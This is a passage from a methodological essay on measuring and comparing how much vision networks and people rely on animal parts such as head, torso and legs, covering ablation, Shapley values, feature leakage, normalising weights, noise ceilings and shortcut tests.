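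Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2024) applied Shapley values to parts in *PCEvE*. For a picture with K parts, they ran the network on all 2^K combinations of visible and covered parts, so seven parts require 128 runs. They filled the covered parts with the picture's average colour. They used children's drawings of people and photographs of cars, but no animals. To check the results, they kept only one part at a time, then removed one part at a time. Across six classes from three datasets, keeping only the part with the highest value gave the best accuracy in all six, and removing it gave the worst in five.

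These checks use the same kind of patches as the values, so they can't detect an effect of the patches. That effect may be small for pencil drawings, because their average colour is nearly that of blank paper. It is a bigger problem for photographs, and Shapley values add to it by including pictures in which almost everything is covered. The control patches and alternative fills described above are therefore even more necessary here than for single ablation.

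Lee and colleagues' summary for a whole class has a different weakness. It counts how often each part has the highest value but ignores the size of the lead. If the head gets 0.51 and the torso 0.49 in every photograph, the summary gives the head 100% and the torso 0%. Averaging the values avoids this.

Shapley values also average differently from the coin-toss design used with people, which weights all combinations of the other parts equally. With three parts, the other two can be covered or visible in four combinations, so each combination gets a weight of 1/4. The Shapley formula gives 1/3 to the combination with both covered, 1/3 to the one with both visible, and 1/6 to each of the two with only one visible. Either average is reasonable, as long as the researcher uses the same one for people and the network.

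### Leakage between parts

Another problem with gradients at a concept feature is that they assign a weight to the feature, which may contain information about other parts of the animal. Rescaling cannot fix this.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this leakage in vision transformers that other groups had trained on large image collections. They compared two ways of getting a feature for one part, such as a bird's head:

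- Late masking runs the whole photograph through the network and then averages the tokens that lie on the head. By that time, the layers have had many chances to mix in information from the wings and tail.
- Early masking cuts the connections between parts in every layer, so the feature for the head can draw only on patches that show the head.

For each feature they trained a simple classifier to predict the bird's attributes, such as the shape of its bill or the colour of its wings. A feature that holds only the head should be good at predicting bills and worse at predicting wings. Part specificity expresses this as a difference:

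part specificity = (accuracy using the right part) − (accuracy using the other parts),

averaged over all parts. Accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. If the head feature predicts head attributes with a score of 0.50 and the features of other parts manage 0.48, the specificity for the head is only 0.02.

For DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, the results were:

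| | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

With late masking, the wrong part was almost as useful as the right one. Low specificity can occur without leakage, because parts resemble each other. A bird with a black head often has black wings, so even a wing feature with no leakage would help to predict the colour of the head. Nothing can leak with early masking, so it shows how much of the overlap comes from this resemblance, and the gap between the columns indicates leakage. The gap is larger for faces, probably because attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are largely unrelated. Its direction was the same for all seven models that Aniraj and colleagues could test both ways, although for one of them the gap on birds was small (0.033 against 0.040).

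Nobody has run this test on the mammal network, so the following is an inference. That network is convolutional, is much smaller than DINOv3, and mixes information across the picture differently. Unlike the transformers' training, its training also pushed the head feature to encode the head. But nothing in its architecture or losses keeps information about the legs out of the head feature, so at least some probably gets in.

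The network's weight of 0.22 for the head is therefore best read as the weight of a feature named "head", whereas people's 0.44 is for the head itself. If all four features contained much of the whole animal, they would be about equally useful to the classifier, and near-equal weights such as 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23 would be unsurprising. However, the same numbers could arise in other ways.

Anyone with the trained network could easily check for leakage by covering each part of the photograph in turn and recording how much each of the four features changes. Wang and Zhu covered the head and looked at the head extractor, but it would be more informative to compare that result with the effect of covering other parts. If covering the legs changes the head feature nearly as much as covering the head does, leakage is severe.

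Giving each extractor only the pixels of its own part can also prevent leakage. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model that does this, which roughly doubles the computation. With strict boundaries between parts, it identified the parts of birds and faces much better than the one-stage version. With soft boundaries, it still did better on faces but worse on birds and chest X-rays.

Ablation and Shapley values largely avoid the issue when researchers cover parts in the photograph itself. If the legs influence the decision through the head feature, covering the legs still removes that influence, and the method attributes it to the legs.

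### Choosing a method

Schinagl and colleagues describe the general trade-off. Methods that pass gradients back through the network are fast, but they are tied to particular designs and can overemphasise edges and texture. Methods that alter the picture measure effects directly but need many runs. A trained explainer is fast once it exists, but somebody has to train one for each network. With only a handful of parts, the cost of altering the picture is small:

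| Question | Method | Runs per photograph, with four regions |
|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the score to a small change in this feature? | Gradient | One forward, one backward |
| How much does this feature add to the present score? | Gradient × activation | One forward, one backward |
| Where should one look for parts or shortcuts missing from the list? | Heat map | One forward, one backward for Grad-CAM |
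| Could the network do without this part? | Single ablation | 5 |
| How should parts that overlap in their usefulness share the credit? | Shapley values | 16 |

The last two methods are the most suitable for comparing a network with people, because the researcher can apply them to both in the same way. In the experiment outlined for 48 people, the 16 versions of each of the 200 photographs make 3,200 pictures, which the network can classify in minutes using the same five animals as options. The researcher should add versions with a control patch for the network, since a grey rectangle is more likely to affect its classifications than people's.

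## Putting both sets of weights on one scale

A ranking from a person and a gradient from a network have no common unit. Wang and Zhu dealt with this by turning both into shares that add up to one:

| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with TCNL | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The two rows look directly comparable, but how far apart they are depends on several choices made before and after the division.

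### Dividing by the sum

If r₁, r₂ and so on are the raw weights, such as falls in a class score, the share of part i is

w_i = r_i / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n).

*Compositional data analysis* (2021) calls this step normalisation or closure. It removes the units, so percentage points of human accuracy and points of class score both become fractions.

Converting the weights to shares also removes their total. Suppose covering the head, torso and legs lowers one network's score by 6, 3 and 1, and another's by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both get shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, although the second network's score hardly changes when any part of the animal is covered, and that network may be relying on the grass. The raw totals, 10 and 1, would show the difference.

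Another drawback is that no share can change alone. If the mammal network's raw weight for shape doubled and nothing else changed, the row would become 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.50. The head's share would fall from 0.22 to 0.17 even though the network relied on the head as much as before. Doubling the head's share to match people's 0.44 would take a raw head weight 2.8 times as large, because raising that weight also raises the total.

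This matters for anyone who correlates shares across photographs or networks. With only two parts, the correlation between their shares is always −1, because any increase in one share reduces the other by the same amount. With four parts the effect is weaker, but a finding that "networks that rely more on the head rely less on the torso" may still arise only because the shares must add up to 100%.

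Raw weights can also be negative, because covering a part sometimes raises the score. Suppose three parts have raw weights of 6, 3 and −1. Dividing by their sum gives 0.75, 0.38 and −0.13, which are not shares in the ordinary sense. Ignoring the minus sign gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which treats evidence against the class as evidence for it. Replacing the negative value with zero gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. None of these methods is clearly right, so it is best to print the raw values too, and to treat people's results the same way.

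### Dividing by the largest weight

Some studies set the largest part weight to 1 and express the others relative to it. Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2015), in *Analyzing structural characteristics of object category representations from their semantic-part distributions*, did this with 283 freehand sketches from 13 categories. They measured how much of each part remained in a version of each sketch cut down to the fewest strokes a computer could still recognise. For dogs, the leg scored 1.000 and the head 0.328.

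The paper calls these results a probability distribution, but the values for the dog's eight listed parts add up to 3.011, not 1. Dividing by that total turns the leg's 1.000 into a share of 0.33 and the head's 0.328 into 0.11. Comparing the undivided 0.328 with a share from the mammal table would overstate the head's weight threefold.

Even the ranking of leg above head is less certain than it looks. The published pseudo-code adds to the "leg" total once for each outlined leg, so a dog drawn with four legs can add four contributions to that total but only one to the head's. Divided among four legs, the leg figure of 1.000 is 0.25 per leg, which is less than the head's 0.328. The head's figure also varies between 0.286 and 0.328, depending on the order in which the computer considers the strokes.

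Dividing by the largest weight has one real advantage, which is that adding a minor part to the list leaves the other numbers alone. For comparing two rows it works badly, because each row gets its own yardstick:

| Largest weight = 1 | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with TCNL | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The torso had the same share in both rows of the original table. Here the network seems to rely on it more than people do, but only because the network's weights are now expressed as multiples of its weight on shape, while people's are expressed as multiples of their weight on the head.

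### Ratios and log-ratios

Shape overlaps the other three parts, so it makes sense to see what happens without it. Removing shape and rescaling the rest gives:

| Without shape | Head | Torso | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with TCNL | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| People | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The torso's weights have changed again, from a tie at 0.22 to 0.33 against 0.27, although the measurements are the same. The ratio of head to torso is 1 for the network and 2 for people in every version of the table, because ratios between parts don't depend on which other parts are listed or on the number we divide by.

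Statisticians usually take the logarithm of such ratios:

log-ratio(head, torso) = log(w_head / w_torso) = log w_head − log w_torso.

On a logarithmic scale, "twice as much" and "half as much" are equally far from equality. The plain average of the ratios 2 and ½ is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a lean towards the head, but their base-2 logarithms are 1 and −1, which average to 0. Each step of 1 is a doubling of the ratio. The log-ratio of head to torso is 1 for people and 0 for the network. For head to shape, it is 1.29 for people and −0.58 for the network. This gap of nearly 1.9 doublings is the largest disagreement in the table and means that people's ratio is about 3.7 times the network's. The head's share alone differs by only a factor of two.

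Another version, the centred log-ratio, compares each part with the geometric mean of the whole row, as described in *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026). It gives one number per part instead of one per pair, which is convenient for long lists. But removing a part from the list changes the geometric mean, and so changes the numbers for the remaining parts. With four parts, the pairwise ratios are few enough to use directly.

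Researchers disagree about whether log-ratios are necessary. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that the case for them rests on incomplete lists, such as a rock sample in which the laboratory measured only five of many components. If the list is complete, they say, one can analyse the shares directly. Their main example is a British survey in which 980 people divided 24 hours among 14 activities. More sleep leaves less time for everything else, so the negative correlations reflect a real trade-off rather than an artefact. Log-ratios are also undefined when a share is zero, and almost half of the entries in that survey were zeros.

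The mammal list is incomplete by this standard because it has no tail and no background, so the ratios are safer to interpret. A list of regions that together cover the whole photograph comes closer to Greenacre and Erb's case. Even then, the total has to be meaningful, like the 24 hours in a day, which stay the same however one divides them. Shares of Shapley values are easier to defend than shares of the falls from single ablation, because only the Shapley values have a meaningful total.

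### Turning a ranking into weights

People's row in the mammal table started as a ranking, so its amounts come from whichever formula the researchers applied. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options with several attributes, has used such formulas for decades, and Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, reviews them. In the notation of Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, i is an item's rank and N is the number of items. For four items the formulas give:

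| Scheme | Before dividing by the sum | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points (rank sum) | N + 1 − i | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/i + (N + 1 − i)/N | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocals | 1/i | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank-order centroid | 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The last scheme, the centroid, averages the four extreme sets of weights that fit a ranking of four items: (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The top item therefore gets a weight of (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4, or 0.52. The centroid is the natural guess for someone who considers all weights that fit the ranking equally likely.

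People's overall order is head, torso, shape and leg. For that order, the points scheme gives the head a weight of 0.40 and the centroid gives it 0.52. The ranking is identical, so the difference of 0.12 comes entirely from the formula. It is more than half the gap of 0.22 between people and the network that the mammal study set out to interpret.

The head's 0.44 in the mammal study is above the points scheme's maximum of 0.40, but any of the other three schemes could produce it, each implying a different level of agreement among participants. Under the sum reciprocal scheme, practically everyone must have put the head first. If everyone who didn't put it first put it second, about five in six put it first under reciprocals, and about two in three under the centroid scheme.

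Tests of the schemes favour the sum reciprocal. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions, and the sum reciprocal came closest on average by every measure. It also did best among the rank-only schemes in Lakmayer and Danielson's simulations, which counted how often each scheme picked the same best option as the true weights. The best scheme depends partly on how people would have expressed their weights. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (2002) found the centroid appropriate when people divide a fixed total, such as 100 points, among the items.

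These tests also concern deliberate choices, not vision. When only a ranking is available, it seems sensible to calculate the weights with at least two schemes and to trust only conclusions that hold under each. In the mammal table, people put the head first and the network doesn't, whichever scheme is used, but whether people weight the head twice as much as the network does depends on the scheme.

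### How far apart are the rows?

The simplest measure of disagreement adds up the absolute differences between the two rows and halves the result:

D = ½ × (|0.44 − 0.22| + |0.22 − 0.22| + |0.16 − 0.23| + |0.18 − 0.33|) = 0.22.

Halving the sum avoids counting the same weight twice, since any weight missing from one part appears in another. D is the share of weight that would have to move between parts to make the rows equal, here 22%. It ranges from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows that give weight to none of the same parts. Researchers who compare heat maps often use the complement, SIM, which sums the smaller of the two values at each location. For the mammal table, SIM is 0.22 + 0.22 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.78, which is 1 − D.

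Giving every item an equal weight of 0.25 provides a baseline for the D of 0.22 between the network and people. These equal weights have a D of 0.19 from people's row, so the network is slightly further from people than equal weights are. The network is also much closer to equal weights (0.08) than to people. Removing shape barely changes the result, since D for the rescaled table is 0.21.

Correlations make the agreement look worse. The Pearson correlation between the rows is −0.41. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the weights, is −0.74 when the network's tied head and torso share the rank of 3.5. Four items are far too few to conclude that the network's priorities are roughly the reverse of people's. Four items have 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match with people's order would occur by chance once in 24 tries. A Spearman correlation of −0.74 or lower would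 occur in 4 of the 24. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one at least as far from zero as −0.41 occurs 59% of the time.

The Spearman correlation also depends on rounding. It would be −0.60 if the unrounded weights were 0.221 for the head and 0.219 for the torso, and −0.80 if they were the other way round.

Correlation also ignores the size of the differences within a row, and more data won't fix that. A made-up network with weights of 0.2595 for the head, 0.2485 for the torso, 0.2455 for the leg and 0.2465 for shape has a correlation of 1 with people's weights, even though its four weights are almost equal and its D is 0.18. For a short list of parts, D is more informative than correlation, and the individual differences are more informative than D.

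Neither measure is enough by itself for long lists or whole heat maps. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) scored predictions of where people look in photographs. A fixed blob in the middle of every picture got a SIM of 0.45, while one person's gaze, used to predict everyone else's, got 0.38. By correlation, the person's gaze scored higher, 0.53 to 0.38. According to the paper, SIM penalizes a map more heavily for missing places where people looked than for marking places where they didn't, while correlation treats both errors alike. A third common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is so sensitive to zeros that a sparse but sensible map can score worse than chance. A network that gives one part no weight would have the same problem.

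### Correcting for the size of a part

A torso usually covers more of the photograph than a head, so it may collect more weight simply by being large. Dividing each weight by the part's area shows how concentrated the weight is:

concentration = (share of the weight) / (share of the animal's area).

A value of 1 means the part has exactly as much weight as expected from its size. Wang and Zhu report no areas, so the areas below are invented. The weights come from the table without shape, because an edge drawing of the whole animal has no area of its own to divide by.

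| | Head | Torso | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (invented) | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| VGG with TCNL, concentration | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| People, concentration | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The network's head and torso weights were equal, but per pixel the head's weight is now almost three times the torso's. For people, the head's weight rises from twice the torso's to five and a half times. The correction multiplies both rows by the same factors, so people's ratio of head to torso is still twice the network's.

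A torso can easily have the most weight of any part but the least per pixel, so the choice of measure depends on the question. Weight per part suits questions about losing a whole part, such as what happens when a fence hides the legs. Weight per pixel suits questions about where the evidence is densest, such as where to crop a photograph or how attention to large and small objects compares. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used a per-pixel measure, dividing the total attention inside each object's outline by the number of pixels there.

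Dividing by area only makes sense for weights that grow with area, such as sums over a heat map. The mammal network's weights are gradients at concept features and don't depend directly on the area of the head in the photograph, so the table above illustrates the method and is not a better estimate. Weights from ablation with equal-sized patches don't need this correction either. Even where the method applies, very small parts cause trouble, because dividing by a few pixels turns a slight error in an eye's outline into a large error in the eye's concentration.

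### Averaging over photographs and animals

Each row of the mammal table stands for five kinds of animal. Here is one set of invented weights that would produce the network's row exactly:

| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs, cows and horses (each) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pandas | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Average of the five classes | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

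This network relies on no cue more than another for four of the animals and recognises pandas mainly from their edge drawing. The published average would be correct, but "the network relies most on shape" would be true only for pandas. Ruling this out would require a separate row for each class.

The result also depends on whether we calculate shares before or after combining photographs. Suppose that in one photograph, covering the head lowers the score by 9 and covering the torso lowers it by 1, while in another the falls are 0.1 and 0.9. If we calculate shares for each photograph and then average them, the head gets (0.90 + 0.10)/2, or 0.50. If we add up the falls first and then calculate shares, it gets 9.1/11, or 0.83. The first method counts every photograph equally, including those in which the network hardly reacts to anything and the shares are mostly noise. The second lets a few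 photographs with large falls dominate. For comparisons with people, adding up first is often better, because one person's response to one photograph is either right or wrong and doesn't give meaningful shares. Both rows should use the same method.

Unequal numbers of pictures per class cause a similar problem. With 400 pictures of cats and 100 of horses, the average over pictures mostly reflects the cats. Averaging within each class first, and then across classes, prevents this. Photographs in which a part is out of view also need a rule. A horse standing in tall grass has no visible legs to cover, and recording a leg weight of zero would wrongly imply that the legs were visible but not used.

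### Human agreement as a limit

People also disagree with each other, so expecting a network to match the average person perfectly would be unfair. Researchers therefore often divide the agreement between network and people by the agreement among people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* did this with the ClickMe maps. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated 0.66. The best of 84 networks scored 38% after division by that number, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25.

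Chang Ortega and colleagues use the same score and give its human ceiling as 1 by construction. But a score of 1 only means that the network matches the players as well as one half of them matches the other half, and a perfect model could do better than that. Each half's average contains noise, whereas a model of the true average would contain none. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, discuss the same problem with brain recordings, where researchers often mistake the correlation between halves for the highest correlation possible. If r is the correlation between halves, the usual estimate of the true limit is

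ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r)).

With r = 0.66, this comes to about 0.89. The figure is approximate because the formula assumes Pearson correlations and the ClickMe study used Spearman's. The best network's 0.25 is 28% of 0.89, compared with 38% of 0.66. Both percentages are valid, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "38% aligned with humans" can't tell which one it is.

The ceiling is itself an estimate, and if it is too low, a network looks better than it is. Maier and colleagues found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings. One reason is that the formulas assume every repetition contains the same underlying signal, which is roughly true of one person tested twice but generally not of different people.

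Networks vary as well, since two training runs from different starting points can give different weights. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each network, correlated the predictions of all 45 pairs, and estimated the highest correlation one could observe as

r_max ≈ √(r_human × r_model).

If people's figure is 0.80 and the network's is 0.50, we should expect a correlation of at most about 0.63. However, if a network's part weights change with every training run, that is a real defect, and correcting for the inconsistency partly hides it. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives the correction formula but reports the uncorrected correlation next to the human ceiling. That seems the best practice, because readers can still do the division themselves.

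Raw scores need to be shown with the human ceiling, which is the score between two people. One measure in Chang Ortega and colleagues' comparison is error consistency, the degree to which a network and a person make mistakes on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce. Between two people it is about 0.39. A network with 0.30 would look poor on a scale that ends at 1, but it would have reached more than three quarters of the human level.

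A lower limit is just as useful. The ClickMe study also tested a single average map, identical for every photograph and brightest near the middle, and only 42 of the 84 networks beat it. For the mammal table, equal weights of 0.25 provide the lower limit, but the upper limit is unknown. The network's D of 0.22 would be a large disagreement if random halves of the participants typically differed by 0.05, but hardly a large one if they differed by 0.20.

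A related formula applies when researchers train a network to be more like people and want to know how much it improved. Knights used a headroom-normalised gain in a 2026 training study:

gain = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero. The gain is the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that training covered. Going from 0.40 to 0.55 and going from 0.80 to 0.85 both give 0.25, although the first improvement is three times as large. If someone retrained the mammal network and its correlation with people rose from −0.41 to 0.30, the gain would be 0.71/1.41, or 0.50.

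The denominator measures the distance to a perfect correlation of 1, which may be unattainable. If human agreement limits the correlation to 0.70, a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 covers half of the available distance, twice what the formula gives. Replacing the 1 with the human ceiling would fix this, but the result would then depend on how well the ceiling is known. The two versions of the formula differ most for photographs on which people disagree most, which are also where Knights found the largest improvements.

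### What to report

Readers can redo most of these calculations for themselves if a study states a few things about both people and the network:

- the raw weights and their total, with the unit, before any division
- the full list of parts, whether it includes background, and whether any items overlap
- the formula that turned rankings or gradients into numbers, and what happened to negative values
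- the weights for each class, the number of photographs behind them, and whether averaging came before or after division
- a margin of error for every weight, covering different people, photographs and training runs
- the areas of the parts, if the weights are per pixel
- D between people and the network, next to D for equal weights and D between two random halves of the people.

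## Finding out why the weights disagree

In the mammal table, people weighted the head more heavily than the network did (0.44 against 0.22) and shape less heavily (0.18 against 0.33). At least seven explanations fit these figures, and several could be true together. Experiments can separate them because they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
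| The measuring method produced the gap | Other methods or training runs give different weights | Cover each part in new photographs; retrain from new random starts |
| The features leak | Covering the head changes the torso, leg and shape features too | Cover one part and record all four features |
| Several parts each suffice | Covering the head or the torso does little, covering both does a lot | Show heads alone and bodies alone |
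| People and the network had different tasks | People's weights shift when they choose among the five species | Give people the network's task |
| The classifier was left free | Human-like weights would give equal accuracy | Retrain only the classifier, with and without a penalty for departing from human weights |
| The network uses a different but valid cue | Accuracy holds under new conditions | Break the link between the label and everything except the cue |
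| The network uses a shortcut | Accuracy falls under new conditions | Break the link between the cue and the label |

Wang and Zhu report none of these tests, so the evidence must come from other networks and from people. It makes sense to work down the table, because a gap that disappears when measured again needs no explanation.

### A second measurement

The network's weights are gradients at concept features, so they depend on each feature's scale. Covering the parts in photographs that the network did not train on avoids this dependence. If the head's share were 0.40 by this method, little of the disagreement would be left to explain.

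Changing the method can reverse the direction of a result. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, compared heat maps from Qwen-VL 2.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, with maps of what people attended to when answering the same questions. With an older method that traced relevance through all the model's layers, the rank correlation between the model's maps and people's was −0.15. It rose to 0.17 when the same method was restricted to the last 12 layers, and to 0.25 with Shen's own method, GLIMPSE. An earlier study of a different model had found −0.20 and concluded that such models look in different places from people. Shen attributes this result to the method, which seems plausible, but the three figures from a single model are better evidence that the method matters than the comparison with the earlier study.

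The human weights could also be wrong, since they come from a ranking and an unknown formula. But people also favor the head in experiments that involve no ranking. In *Time Course of Visual Attention in Infant Categorization of Cats Versus Dogs* (Quinn, Doran and colleagues, 2009), infants aged three to four months saw a series of cats, then a new cat next to a dog. Infants who look longer at the dog have noticed that it belongs to a different category. They looked longer at the dog when they saw whole animals or only heads, but not when they saw only bodies.

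Quinn and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 14 slightly older infants. The head took up about 18% of the animal's area but accounted for 45% of the time they spent looking at the animal. This preference disappeared when the pictures were upside down, so the contrast of the eyes and mouth can't fully explain it. Infants' looking times are very different from adults' decision weights, but the head's lead in the ranking survey is probably real, even if its size is wrong.

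Retraining the network shows whether its weights were an accident of one training run. The evidence on whether heat maps stay the same between runs is mixed. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, heat maps made with one method correlated at about 0.85 across the ten copies of each network. But *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes a setup in which three training runs on the same data distribution ended in three different patterns, which it calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) warns that maps can vary between runs, although its own correlations between models, calculated over regions of the image, were stable.

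For the mammals, ten training runs would be a reasonable start. If shape ranked first in only four of them, its weight of 0.33 would be little evidence about this kind of network. If it ranked first in all ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the measuring method could still be making the same error in every run.

### Leaking features and interchangeable parts

If the four features share information, a low weight on the head feature doesn't mean the head itself matters little. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) replaced the pixels of one part with the image's mean colour and measured how much evidence several existing models still attributed to that part. The models kept 75–95% of the original amount, which must have come from the rest of the image. When the researchers made each model encode every region separately, so no information could pass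 between regions, accuracy on bird species fell by 33 to 82 points, depending on the model. These were all vision transformers, unlike the mammal network.

Leakage may hide reliance on the head in particular. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score bird attributes, such as wing colour, from small patches of the photograph. The model used patches on the head as a proxy for attributes of the body, wings and tail. One reason is that every picture of a species had the same attribute labels, so anything that identified the species also predicted its wing attributes. The mammal network learned from images of the actual parts in each photograph, which should reduce this problem, but its features could still carry some information about the head.

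Suppose, for example, that the head, torso and leg features each add 3 points to the score, so each has a weight of one third. Covering the head in the photograph removes all 3 points from the head feature, but also 1 point from each of the other two. The score falls from 9 to 4, so the head's real share is 5/9, or 0.56, rather than one third.

Near-equal weights could also mean that the network can identify an animal from any one of several parts. This could be tested, as in the infant experiment, by showing the network only heads, then only bodies. Guessing among five mammals gives 20%. If the network scored 80% on heads and 80% on bodies, either would be enough, and the weights of 0.22 would reflect a lack of preference. If it scored 80% on heads and 35% on bodies, it would depend on the head much as the infants did, and the gradients would not have shown this. As with any ablation, the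 result should hold with more than one fill.

### What people were asked

People ranked the parts once for all five mammals, while the network had to tell those five apart in individual photographs. Someone thinking about mammals in general may well rank the head first, but a panda's black and white coat is enough to distinguish it from cats, dogs, cows and horses. If this difference in task explains the disagreement, people's weights should move towards the network's when they do the same five-way task, and they should move most for pandas.

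For cats and dogs, a narrower task doesn't seem to remove the preference for the head. In *Heads You Win, Tails You Lose*, Spencer and colleagues (1997) made pictures of cat heads on dog bodies and dog heads on cat bodies. Four-month-old infants relied on the head. So did adults, both when they rated how typical an animal looked and when they chose a category. But the adults' reaction times suggested that the most important information may change with the task. Cats and dogs are only one of the ten pairs among the five mammals, and their bodies are more alike than, say, those of a cat and a cow.

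The word "shape" causes another mismatch. In *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), infants could tell cats from dogs by the outline of the head, but not by the outline of the body. An adult who uses the head's outline would probably call it "head", while the network's reliance on the same outline could be counted under "shape". Some of the weight missing from the head may therefore be included in the 0.33 for shape. If so, covering the head should change the shape feature a good deal.

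### Exchanging heads

The cat–dog pictures would work for networks too. Suppose a network labels 75 out of 100 such pictures by the head and 15 by the body, and gives some other answer for 10. It follows the head in 83% of the pictures it labels as a cat or dog (75 of 90). The number of other answers is worth reporting too, because a large number would mean that the pictures confuse the network. Swapping the heads of two cats is a useful control, since any drop in the "cat" score must then come from the seam or a mismatch in pose or lighting.

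*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) uses a similar idea to explain a network's decisions about birds. A program replaces regions of one photograph with the same parts from another species until the network's decision changes. Swapping parts leaves no grey hole in the picture, but it mixes two species, so it shows which part has more influence when the parts indicate different birds. In an ordinary photograph, all the parts belong to the same species, and the network may combine them.

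In the mammal network, researchers could also swap the features themselves between photographs. The classifier receives four separate blocks of numbers, so they could combine the head feature from a photograph of a cat with the other three features from a photograph of a dog. If replacing the head in the photograph often changed the label but replacing the head feature rarely did, the head's influence would be reaching the classifier through the other features.

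### The free classifier

Wang and Zhu's own explanation is that training constrained the features but left the classifier free to weight them. To test this, a researcher could freeze the four feature extractors and retrain only the classifier, half of the time with an added penalty for departing from the human weights:

penalty = (w_head − 0.44)² + (w_torso − 0.22)² + (w_leg − 0.16)² + (w_shape − 0.18)².

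The penalty for the published weights is about 0.076. If training could bring it close to zero while keeping accuracy at 82%, the features support a human-like weighting, but nothing in ordinary training favors it. If accuracy fell to 70%, the features probably don't support such a weighting, and the classifier's freedom to vary its weights without losing accuracy would explain only part of the disagreement.

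The penalty can also succeed for the wrong reason. A classifier could put more weight on the head feature by using information about the torso that had leaked into it. Its weights would then resemble people's while its decision still depended on the torso, so the researcher would have to confirm any improvement by covering the parts.

### A different cue that works

If the gap survives these tests and the network really does rely on overall shape more than people do, it may have found other good evidence. Shen gives two examples of questions about pictures that Qwen-VL 2.5 answered correctly. In the first, the question was what type of tennis court the picture showed. People attended to the player, while the model's heat map was bright over the orange surface and the lines. In the second, the question was whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. Human viewers attended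 to the body of the boat, while the heat map was bright over the oars and the splash.

The tennis example is more convincing, because the surface defines a clay court, while a player can stand on any kind of court. Here the model's evidence seems better than people's. But a heat map alone doesn't prove that the model used the surface. A firmer test would be to recolour the court green and see whether the model's answer changed.

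The same method also found mismatches where the model answered wrongly. When asked which sex used a restroom, the model focused on the sinks instead of the urinals and answered "unisex", when the correct answer was "male". When asked about the light source in another room, it focused on a ceiling lamp and missed the sunlit window. The heat maps showed a different focus from people's in all four pictures, so the mismatch alone could not have shown which answers were wrong.

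### Polar bears on grass

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in CLIP models, which match images with text. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. They had one CLIP model label the photographs, choosing among 1,000 labels, and compared the backgrounds on which it did best and worst for each animal.

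| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |

Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.13% to 36.95%. This drop overstates the problem, because the researchers kept only animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points. The drops for the 20 other CLIP models they tested, between 9.39 and 24.20 points, are a fairer guide.

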